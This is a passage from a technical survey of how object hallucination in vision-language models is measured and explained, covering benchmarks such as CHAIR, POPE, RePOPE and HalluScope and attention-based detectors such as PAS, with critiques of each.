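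The wording of the request also affects the score. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that LLaVA's CHAIR scores varied more across four similar prompts than its scores on yes-or-no questions. Scores from different tests are even harder to compare. On AMBER, a test with its own photographs and labels, *SAKED* (2026) reports a per-object hallucination rate of 5.5% for LLaVA-1.5, far below the 17.9% that Sandhu and colleagues found for long captions of COCO images. The newer Qwen2.5-VL had a per-object rate of 3.7% on AMBER, with hallucinations in 16.1% of its captions.

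### Measures without a fixed list of objects

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces CHAIR's word list with a language model, which picks out the objects in a caption and in the human captions of the same image. An object detector adds others it finds in the image. A second model turns each object's name into a list of numbers, and a matching procedure pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If $s(o)$ is the similarity between object $o$ and its partner, the score for the whole caption is

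$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{o} s(o)$$

Correct objects therefore cannot make up for an invented one. Because the method uses similarity, it penalises "wolf" less than "potato" if the image shows a dog. It does not penalise a caption for objects mentioned only as possible, as in "there may be a Frisbee".

Petryk and colleagues tested how often each measure picked out a wrong object in captions known to contain an error.

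| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions with errors marked by experts | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| COCO captions with one object swapped for a similar one | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| Captions with a swapped object, including kinds outside COCO | 14.4% | 45.2% |

CHAIR did better in the second test because the swapped words came from its own list. ALOHa did better in the other two but still missed most errors. The captions marked by experts were especially hard because they also contained wrong actions and relations, which neither measure covers. ALOHa can also miss an invented object when the reference captions mention a similar one. It missed an invented electric guitar, for example, because the reference captions mentioned an acoustic one. Because ALOHa relies on a commercial language model, its scores may change when the company updates or withdraws the model.

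ALOHa also needs good human captions for each image. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for long captions that does not need human annotations.

Ben-Kish and colleagues instead created a set of images called OpenCHAIR. A language model wrote captions with varied objects, and an image generator turned them into about 5,000 pictures. People then removed the 3% that did not match their captions or were of poor quality. The set covers about 2,400 kinds of object, over half of which appear at most three times. To score a captioning model, a language model judges from the original caption whether the picture would contain each object the captioning model mentioned.

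The researchers checked over 400 of these judgements by hand for each measure. They averaged the accuracy for real and invented objects so that the rarer invented ones counted equally. OpenCHAIR averaged 93% to 95%, depending on the captioning model, and CHAIR averaged 77% to 90%. The researchers tested the two measures on different images, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the images were.

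A caption used to generate an image rarely lists everything in the image. If the generator adds a window to a room, a captioning model that mentions the window may be marked wrong. *AdaIAT* (2026) describes a later version of the procedure that lets the language model answer "uncertain" about an object and leaves such objects out of the rate.

BLIP-2's per-object rate of invented objects was 1.7% with CHAIR on COCO and 17.0% on OpenCHAIR. OpenCHAIR's images are artificial, and some of the objects counted as errors may really be in them, so the gap does not show that BLIP-2 is ten times worse with unusual objects. But the choice of measure still matters, because a remedy aimed at COCO's 80 kinds of object lowered the CHAIR rate to 1.3% and left the OpenCHAIR rate at 17.0%.

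## Asking models whether an object is in the picture

CHAIR scores depend on how much a model writes, and a small change in the instruction can make a chat-style model write far more. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows this with five such models and 2,000 COCO photographs. The researchers asked each model first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description".

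| Model | Words, short caption | Captions with an invented object | Words, brief description | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

Four of the models wrote longer captions after the second instruction, and the share of captions with an invented object roughly doubled or tripled. mPLUG-Owl ranked ahead of LLaVA after the first instruction but behind it after the second.

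Li and colleagues asked models about objects directly. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each, such as "Is there a car in the image?" Three of the questions are about objects in the photograph and three are about absent objects. To score an answer, a program only has to recognise "yes" or "no".

### Three ways to choose an absent object

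POPE has three versions, which differ only in which absent objects they ask about. The imaginary kitchen photograph would not qualify for the test, because the mug, labeled as a cup in COCO, is the only labeled object in it. Suppose the photograph also shows an oven and a microwave. Each version would then ask about the cup, the oven and the microwave, and its other three questions might be as follows.

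| Version | How it picks absent objects | Possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of the 80 kinds that the photograph lacks | zebra, kite, toothbrush |
| Popular | The kinds most frequent in the whole dataset | person, chair, car |
| Adversarial | The kinds that most often accompany a cup, an oven or a microwave | sink, fridge, bowl |

Accuracy fell from the first version to the third. The versions ask about the same present objects, so the fall comes almost entirely from wrong "yes" answers about absent ones. One can calculate the rate of these errors from the published accuracy and recall.

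| Model and measure | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, accuracy | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| InstructBLIP, "yes" to absent objects | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4, accuracy | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, "yes" to absent objects | 27% | 46% | 50% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data. Most of these models' instruction data came from COCO, so a model that learned which objects usually appear together in COCO photographs would be more likely to report a fridge in a picture of an oven. Consistent with this, in photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects that four of the models invented were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables.

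That share is weaker evidence than it seems, because models also mention common objects most often when they are right. The three versions of POPE are better evidence, but frequent objects appear alongside almost everything, so the popular and adversarial lists overlap. Only the change from the popular version to the adversarial one isolates the effect of co-occurrence. Between those two versions, wrong "yes" answers rose by 13 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 4 for MiniGPT-4. Visual resemblance may explain some of that increase, since a model could mistake a kitchen cupboard for a fridge.

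This study left the training data unchanged. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues had retrained captioning models without the object pairs that appeared in the test, and those models invented more objects. Together, the two studies are good evidence that co-occurrence in training data contributes to the errors, but they do not show that it explains most of them.

### The habit of saying yes

POPE's scores come from four counts. True positives (TP) are "yes" answers about present objects, and false positives (FP) are "yes" answers about absent ones. True negatives (TN) are "no" answers about absent objects, and false negatives (FN) are "no" answers about present ones.

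$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + TN + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{share of yes} = \frac{TP + FP}{TP + FP + TN + FN}$$

The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall as it does in TextHalu-Bench. The first three rows of the table are hypothetical, and the others are results from the adversarial version.

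| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| Always answers "no" | 50.0% | – | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Right on 65% of both kinds of question | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0 | 50.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| LLaVA | 50.8% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 67.0 | 99.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4% | 67.7% | 93.3% | 78.5 | 69.0% |

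A model that always answers "yes" gets a higher F1 score than one that is right 65% of the time. MultiModal-GPT always answered "yes", and the first LLaVA model nearly always did. Their F1 scores don't show how well they can recognise objects, so F1 is of little use without the share of "yes" answers.

The habit of answering "yes" also undermines one of the paper's arguments for POPE, that LLaVA's POPE scores vary less with the wording than its CHAIR scores do. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question, but it answered "yes" to at least 95% of POPE's questions with the standard wording. A model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7 with any wording, so the stable scores may come from the habit rather than from the test.

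Precision also depends on how many of the questions are about absent objects. Suppose a photograph contains 4 of COCO's 80 kinds of object, and a model answers "yes" to 95% of questions about present objects and 5% of questions about absent ones. If the two types of question are equally common, precision is 95%. If the model is asked about all 80 kinds, it gives on average 3.8 correct "yes" answers and 3.8 wrong ones, so precision is 50%. *THRONE* reports a version of POPE that asks about every kind of object, in which LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, and concludes that POPE severely underestimates errors. This conclusion is fair if errors are counted as false objects per photograph, but a fall in precision does not show that the model is more likely to get any single question wrong.

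### Wrong labels in the answer key

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked POPE's labels in *RePOPE*. Two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each object. Of the objects labeled present in POPE, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labeled absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous.

Most wrong "yes" labels were for look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels were usually for objects that were hard to spot, like a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Teddy bears were ambiguous because COCO's annotators had labelled only some of them as bears.

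Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous questions changed the ranking of the 17 models in the study. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The top eight had been within 0.8 points of one another, so small changes could reorder them. The correction also lowered the share of questions about present objects from half to 43%. InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" 54% of the time and InternVL2.5-78B 44%, so the old labels had favored the model that said "yes" too readily.

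Label errors don't fully explain the effect of co-occurrence. Wrong or ambiguous labels affected 1.6% of the absent objects in the random version and 9.5% in the adversarial one. That difference of about 8 points is much smaller than the 28-point rise in InstructBLIP's wrong "yes" answers. Label errors matter more for better models. Ovis2-8B wrongly answered "yes" for 1.5% of absent objects in the random version and 8.8% in the adversarial one, and bad labels could account for nearly all of that gap. With corrected labels, though, it still averaged about twice as many wrong "yes" answers on the other two versions as on the random one.

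On the corrected random version, roughly half of most models' wrong "yes" answers are about objects that COCO's annotators also mislabelled. A model that mistakes a scooter for a motorcycle has misidentified something in the picture, which is a different failure from adding a fridge to a kitchen without one.

Strong models now get so few POPE questions wrong that most of their apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers from a single look at the image when it rates the answer as reliable. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of those quick answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous objects, and 56 were real errors. A gain of a point or two on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence of better vision.

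### Assigning a cause to each error

A wrong answer on POPE could come from poor vision or from expectations about what a scene usually contains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate the two by changing one at a time. They generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object and without an expected one. For example, an office scene might have a rubber duck at one side of the desk and no keyboard.

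Each scene has ten test items. Four ask about the out-of-place object and differ only in the text before the question. The first has no added text. In the other three, the speaker falsely says that they suspect, believe or are certain that the object is absent. Four more items ask about the missing object at the same four levels, from no added text to certainty. The last two ask about the out-of-place object with no added text but crop the image, one to the object and its neighbours and the other to the object alone.

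The score for vision, PerceptionAbility, is the percentage of correct answers on the two kinds of cropped image. The other score, PriorRobust, measures resistance to the added text. For each object, Wang and colleagues average the error rates $e_0$ to $e_3$ over the four levels, giving the end levels half weight:

$$A = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}e_0 + e_1 + e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3}{3} \qquad \text{PriorRobust} = 100 - \frac{A_{\text{present}} + A_{\text{absent}}}{2}$$

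If a model denies that the duck is present in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases as the statements get stronger, $A_{\text{present}}$ is 25. If $A_{\text{absent}}$ is 5, PriorRobust is 85.

| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" (hypothetical) | 60.0% | 100 | 50 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 69.9% | 85.5 | 65.7 |
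| InternVL2.5 78B | 72.8% | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 72.3% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The models differ much more in PriorRobust than in PerceptionAbility. InstructBLIP acknowledged about as many cropped objects as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but the text swayed its answers far more often. Size alone did not help, since InternVL2.5 8B was slightly more resistant to the text than the 78B version.

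The first row shows a weakness in the design. All cropped images contain the object in question, so a model that tends to answer "yes" gets a higher PerceptionAbility score, which may partly explain InstructBLIP's 89.1. Including cropped images without the object would have exposed this tendency.

The two causes are also less separate than the scores suggest. Wang and colleagues varied both together for four InternVL2.5 models and found that cropping reduced denials at every level of added text, while stronger text increased them at every crop. But cropping an office picture down to a duck removes the surroundings that made the duck unlikely, so it weakens the expectation that no duck is there as well as strengthening the visual evidence. A user's false claim also differs from other text, because a model that gives way to "I am certain" may be deferring to the user rather than expecting a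 fridge in a kitchen. PriorRobust therefore measures resistance to suggestion more than it measures the language prior behind most invented objects.

Image editing does not seem to have caused the results. Visible traces of editing did not correlate significantly with wrong "yes" answers in the ten models checked, and a smaller set based on 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

### Where current models stand

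Newer models answer most simple questions about everyday objects correctly, but they still make visual mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and other companies on 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

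The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when a group of question variants counted only if the model was consistently right across the variants and across repeated tries. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, with 92.4%. Part of the drop is expected because the model has to be right several times. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, four answers are all right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more relevant to a blind person who asks about one medicine bottle after another.

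Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam, which also covers arithmetic, logic and following instructions. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. The visual questions include counting and naming colours, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models invent objects. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in current models.

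### Does a correct answer predict a correct caption?

Li and colleagues argued that a model's answers about objects agree with its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP also answered "yes" about all 664 objects in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of its 1,034.

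This agreement is easy to achieve because InstructBLIP's captions, at about eight words long, left out nearly everything, and most objects in any caption are real. The totals don't separate out the invented objects, which are the informative cases. The 73 objects that MiniGPT-4 mentioned but did not later confirm are 7% of the total, close to its CHAIR rate of 7% to 9% for invented objects, so most of them could be invented.

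Comparisons between models, however, suggest that POPE scores are a poor guide to how often a model invents objects in its descriptions. *THRONE* uses language models to judge which objects a long description claims are present. Across 11 models, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.2 with POPE's, or 0.4 with the version of POPE that includes every kind of object. Eleven models is a small sample, but a change in training led to the same conclusion. When LLaVA-1.5 learned to list present and absent objects before answering, the precision of the objects in its descriptions rose from 69.9% to 86.1%, while its F1 score on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7.

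A single model can also contradict itself. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that included a clock in its caption, then correctly answered "no" when asked whether there was one. According to the paper, a direct question reduces the influence of the language prior. A caption gives that prior many chances to add something, whereas *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a POPE answer takes a single token. But the follow-up questions covered only invented objects, so a model that habitually said "no" would have seemed to correct itself every time.

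A model can also correctly leave an object out of its description, then wrongly say it is present when asked. In *THRONE*'s example, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a car. The description didn't mention a traffic light, but when a question introduced one, the model wrongly said that it was there and that the man was standing near it.

The most direct evidence comes from *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which used 108 COCO photographs. For each one, the researchers chose an absent object and added the numbers that represent it to the model's internal activity while the model processed the image or wrote its answer. Without this injection, when asked whether the absent object was in the picture, the model answered "yes" for 7% of photographs, and it never mentioned the object in a one-sentence caption. With the injection, "yes" answers rose to 12–19%, but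 injecting the numbers for an unrelated object or random numbers had a similar effect.

The captions changed far more than the yes-or-no answers. Injection while the model was writing put the object in up to 42% of captions, and injection into the image's part of the input put it in 87%. Injecting random numbers or unrelated objects never put it there. The interventions are artificial, so these rates don't predict how often the model invents objects in normal use. But they show that a change inside a model can put an absent object in many of its captions while barely affecting its yes-or-no answers.

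## Tracing an invented object to the image, the prompt or earlier words

A model that writes "a mug on a kitchen counter next to a fridge" for the kitchen photograph could have invented the fridge for any of three reasons. The vision encoder may have passed on too little information to rule a fridge out. The request may have suggested one. Or having already written "kitchen counter" may have made "fridge" a likely continuation. Researchers have tested each explanation by changing one factor and keeping the others as constant as they could.

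### What the vision encoder already records

In 2024, Yufang Liu and colleagues attributed invented objects to the encoder. They tested whether CLIP could pick the accurate caption for an image when the other captions contained invented objects. It was right only 10% to 20% of the time, and they concluded that the encoder could not represent images in enough detail.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, left CLIP as it was and changed only how it scores a caption. Their fine-grained score averages the CLIP score $c$ of the whole caption $s$ with the scores of its $N$ nouns, each taken alone:

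$$F(s) = \frac{c(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(n_i)}{N + 1}$$

Suppose CLIP gives the correct caption, "a mug and a kettle on a counter", a score of 0.30, and gives the same caption with "next to a fridge" added 0.31, so the wrong caption scores higher. Scored alone, "mug" gets 0.26, "kettle" and "counter" get 0.24 each, and "fridge" gets 0.14. The fine-grained score is then 0.26 for the correct caption and 0.24 for the wrong one.

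| Source of the images | Ordinary CLIP score | Fine-grained score | CLIP retrained for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 22.6% | 62.2% | 84.0% |
| Flickr30K | 22.6% | 62.2% | 89.2% |
| NoCaps | 12.4% | 46.6% | 85.2% |

The encoder's output for each image was the same in the first two columns. If the fine-grained score works as intended, that output already contained enough information to detect many of the invented objects, and the whole-caption score obscured that information.

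Part of the gain may arise because captions with an added object contain an extra noun. Single nouns probably score lower than full sentences, so any extra noun would lower the average, whether or not the object is in the image. Scoring captions with extra *real* objects would show how much of the gain comes from this.

Retraining CLIP raised accuracy further, but it may have helped mainly by changing how the model encodes text. Oh and Hwang compared CLIP's outputs before and after retraining and found that the text encoder's outputs had shifted differently for accurate captions than for captions with invented objects. The retrained CLIP encoder also did not reliably help a complete vision-language model. When Liu and colleagues built it into one, accuracy on one POPE test fell from 85.4% to 81.2%.

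Oh and Hwang's attempt to improve a complete model is unconvincing. They used the fine-grained score to discard the worst 30% of LLaVA's pre-training data, which raised accuracy on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, from 50.6% to 55.5%. Discarding 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% gave between 50.1% and 51.8%. Vo and colleagues' work on five-legged animals is better evidence that information gets past the encoder, because they could still detect the extra leg from the decoder's last layer when the model answered "four".

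### Questions that assume an object

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built HalluScope to test how much the wording of a question matters. It has two sets of 3,000 COCO photographs, with four questions about each photograph. For a picture of a baseball game, the first three ask whether it contains a baseball bat (present), a statue (absent and out of place) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth assumes the cap is there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A separate language model judges the answer, which passes only if it rejects that assumption.

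The table gives the share of correct responses on the set whose candidate objects come from COCO's labels.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Rejects the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo 7B | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
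| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |

The last two columns cover the same absent objects in the same photographs. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied 54.6% of the objects when asked directly, but rejected the assumption that they were present for only 6.3%. So for at least 48% of the photographs, it denied the object in one answer and accepted it in another. Qwen2.5-VL did the same for at least 17%. Poor vision can't explain these cases, because the model also gave the right answer about the same picture.

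Some of them may be charitable readings of a badly worded question. Batters usually wear helmets, so a model that describes the logo on the helmet may have silently corrected the questioner's word. As with POPE, visual resemblance may also explain part of the drop between the second and third columns, since a cap looks like a helmet.

They then trained the models to prefer answers that fit the image, adjusting only the decoder. Averaged over the two sets, LLaVA-1.5 now rejected 83.5% of false assumptions, up from 5.9%, and Qwen2-VL rejected 80.4%, up from 58.0%. The encoder's existing output was therefore good enough to support far better answers. But the training also made LLaVA more likely to deny things in general. It recognised 87.4% of present objects, down from 94.9%, and on a separate test its accuracy on questions that *correctly* assume an object is present fell from 100% to 75.5%.

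The prompt "Describe this image" names no object, so this kind of error matters less for captions than for follow-up questions. A blind user who asks what is written on the bottle's label may be assuming the object is a bottle.

### Taking the image away from a finished caption

To test the influence of earlier words, researchers can keep the caption and remove the image. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 write a caption, then fed the same words through the model again without the picture. At each token they compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, $P$ with the image and $Q$ without it, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

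$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_w Q(w) \log_2 \frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

The measure is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two sets share no likely words. With the made-up kitchen figures from the start of this reference, it is about 0.04 when the kettle is mostly out of frame and 0.35 when the kettle is in plain view.

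For the plotted photograph, many tokens had low values. The image mattered most at the start of the caption and in the first tokens of some later sentences. After those points, the probabilities with and without the image ran nearly parallel.

A low value does not mean that a word is wrong. For example, "of" follows "in front" regardless of what the picture shows. The caption also carries information from the image indirectly, as it did for Rohrbach and colleagues' text-only predictor. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues acknowledge that a detector based on this comparison can penalise true descriptions of ordinary scenes.

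Comparing the runs with and without the image does help somewhat in finding errors. The researchers trained a small classifier to mark caption tokens as accurate or inaccurate from LLaVA's internal activity, using labels from three object detectors. Its F1 score for inaccurate tokens was 71.7 with the difference between the two runs, 66.1 with the ordinary run alone, and 63.8 with the run that had no image. The last score is surprisingly high for a classifier with no information about the picture, and the researchers suspect that it learned where in a caption errors tend to occur.

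When asked directly whether the objects it had named in 500 captions were present, LLaVA answered no for about 10% of them. The detectors tended not to find those objects either. For those objects, at least, the model had enough visual information to answer a simple question correctly.

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, researchers at Princeton use a similar test to sort individual errors. They replace the photograph with a plain grey image and check whether the model still predicts the invented word, such as "fridge". If it does, the earlier text was enough to produce the word. If it doesn't, something in the photograph contributed, although the text may have too.

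### Why invented objects come late

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) named three factors behind invented objects: co-occurrence in training data, the model's uncertainty about a word, and the object's position in the caption. Later work has confirmed the pattern for position many times. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues found the same pattern in 16,000 InstructBLIP captions whose errors people had marked, so it does not depend on COCO's list of objects.

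Zheng and colleagues found that cropping a photograph made invented objects appear earlier in the caption. They got the same effect without changing the image by putting two sentences of description into the prompt and asking the model for other details. The more description they supplied, the earlier the invented objects appeared. This fits a model that has run short of things to name, whereas the usual explanation was that errors accumulate as a text gets longer. However, asking for "other" details also pushes the model towards things it is less sure of.

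They also tested the model on each photograph with five different prompts. Only about 30% of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in a single response, and the rest were of objects that recurred. The inventions would probably vary more if they came from whichever words the model happened to write. Something about each photograph, perhaps its general setting or a shape that looks like the absent object, must lead the model to invent the same objects repeatedly.

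Models normally describe large, clear objects first and leave the doubtful ones for later. When the Princeton group asked models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, invented objects appeared much earlier. A late position may therefore be mostly a sign that an object was hard to recognise.

### The Prelim Attention Score

Attention heads in a decoder, like those in CLIP's encoder, gather information according to their weights. They draw on everything before the current word, which includes a start marker, the image, the request and the caption so far. If "fridge" gets most of its information from "kitchen counter" and little from the image, the word may be a guess.

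Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, turned this idea into the Prelim Attention Score. "Prelim" is their word for the part of the caption already written. For the object word at position $k$, the score is the attention that goes to those words, averaged over the $H$ heads of one layer:

$$\text{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \; \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(h)}(k, j)$$

The image and request take up the first $m$ positions, and $A^{(h)}(k, j)$ is head $h$'s attention weight on position $j$. If two heads have 30% and 50% of their attention on the earlier caption words, the score is the average, 0.4. A higher score is supposed to indicate a greater risk that the object is invented.

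The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. Across three models and two sets of photographs, PAS averaged 85.0%, against 80.3% for the best rival, which adds up attention to the image. They also tried a more direct test, which compares the model's prediction for the actual photograph with its average prediction for a collection of other photographs. The best version of this test reached 82.2%. It needs an extra run of the model for every photograph in the collection, whereas PAS uses weights the model has already computed.

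*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) is Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement, published when the team presented PAS at a computer vision conference in June 2026. In it, a team member calls the score an "internal monitor" that can help identify where a model begins to rely too heavily on its own words. The laboratory suggests medical imaging and engineering diagrams as eventual uses.

The formula adds up the weights on all earlier caption words, so a head's score can rise simply because the caption is longer. Suppose the image and request take up 600 positions and a head spreads its attention evenly, regardless of content. Its score is 10/610, or 1.6%, after 10 caption words and 100/700, or 14.3%, after 100. Since invented objects come late in captions, this score would detect them fairly well even though the head ignores content.

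Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' results suggest this problem. PAS worked best in the decoder's first layer, where the word being processed has not yet received any information from the image. In that layer, low attention to the request detected invented objects about as well as high attention to the caption did (84.7% against 84.8%), and low attention to the start marker reached 83.5%. A longer caption would dilute attention to both the request and the start marker.

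The Princeton group found that PAS averaged 81.2% across six models, while a word's position in the caption alone averaged 79.7%. They then deleted the sentences before an object word in captions by a larger LLaVA-1.5 and recalculated the word's score. As a control, they replaced those sentences with text that gave no information about the picture. Both changes remove the content, but only deletion moves the word closer to the start of the caption. Position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS.

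PAS detected this model's invented objects almost as well when a grey image replaced the photograph. When the model had described small objects first, PAS did little better than chance. PAS takes little computation and may still be useful as a warning on ordinary captions, but these results don't support the laboratory's description of it, because a monitor for medical images has to respond to the image.

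### Why attention weights mislead

A word's position in the caption also distorts comparisons of how much attention goes to the image. Several earlier studies reported that models attend to the image more when naming real objects than when naming invented ones. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) compared words at the same position in LLaVA-1.5's captions and found the opposite at most positions. The following hypothetical figures show how both findings can be true.

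| | Image attention early in caption | Image attention late in caption | Share of mentions that come early | Average image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

In both halves of the caption, models attend more to the image when naming invented objects than real ones. The overall average for invented objects is still lower because most of them come late, when attention to the image is lower for every word. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition also skews the comparison, because models repeat real objects more often than invented ones and attend less to the image on later mentions. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

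Total attention also says nothing about where in the image it goes. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, divided photographs into regions by category, such as sofa or dog, and measured how widely each word's attention was spread over the $|C|$ categories:

$$\text{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|} \sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of image attention that goes to category $c$. The result is 0 if all the attention goes to one category and 1 if it is spread equally across them. In their examples, invented objects had higher values, most clearly in the middle layers. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that invented objects in the same caption had similar, scattered attention. A model can therefore attend strongly to the picture without locating a fridge in it. But scattered attention could result from searching for an absent object, which would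 make it a symptom of the error rather than its cause.

Attention does carry some information once position has been dealt with. Zohrabi and colleagues' detector makes two estimates of the probability that an object is real. One, $g$, uses only its position and the number of times the caption mentions it. The other, $f$, adds the attention of individual heads and the model's confidence, and comes from training data balanced so that position and repetition alone predict nothing. The detector combines them as

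$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1 - f)(1 - g)}$$

An object with $f = 0.6$ has a 93% chance of being real if $g$ is 0.9, but 60% if $g$ is 0.5. When the researchers used the detector to remove or avoid doubtful objects, 19.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions still contained an invented object. The figure was 22.0% when the detector lacked the detailed attention data, and 36.1% when it lacked position and repetition.

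### Changing the attention

Altering the weights can reveal more about cause than only reading them. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) first switched off attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and recorded how the probability of invented words changed. The 20 heads whose removal reduced it most gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. This ratio averaged 2.4 across all heads and 1.5 across the 20 with the least effect. The influential heads also behaved more like the same heads in Vicuna, the text-only model from which LLaVA was built.

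The researchers then rebalanced those 20 heads while the model generated text. If a head's attention to text exceeds a threshold, their method multiplies its weights on text by 0.1 and its weights on the image by 3.5. A head that favoured text by 5.1 to 1 then favours the image by almost 7 to 1. A second step evens out attention concentrated on a few tokens.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | F1 for objects | General ability (MM-Vet) |
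|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51.8% | 13.7% | 0.83 | 27.6 |
| Rebalancing only | 32.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 30.5 |
| Evening out only | 48.6% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 28.0 |
| Both | 28.8% | 8.6% | 0.86 | 32.0 |

Rebalancing accounted for most of the improvement, and the higher F1 suggests that the captions did not improve merely by leaving out real objects. The benefit was smaller in short captions. With a 64-token limit, the share of captions with an invented object fell by 29%, from 20.8% to 14.8%, compared with a 44% reduction at 256 tokens.

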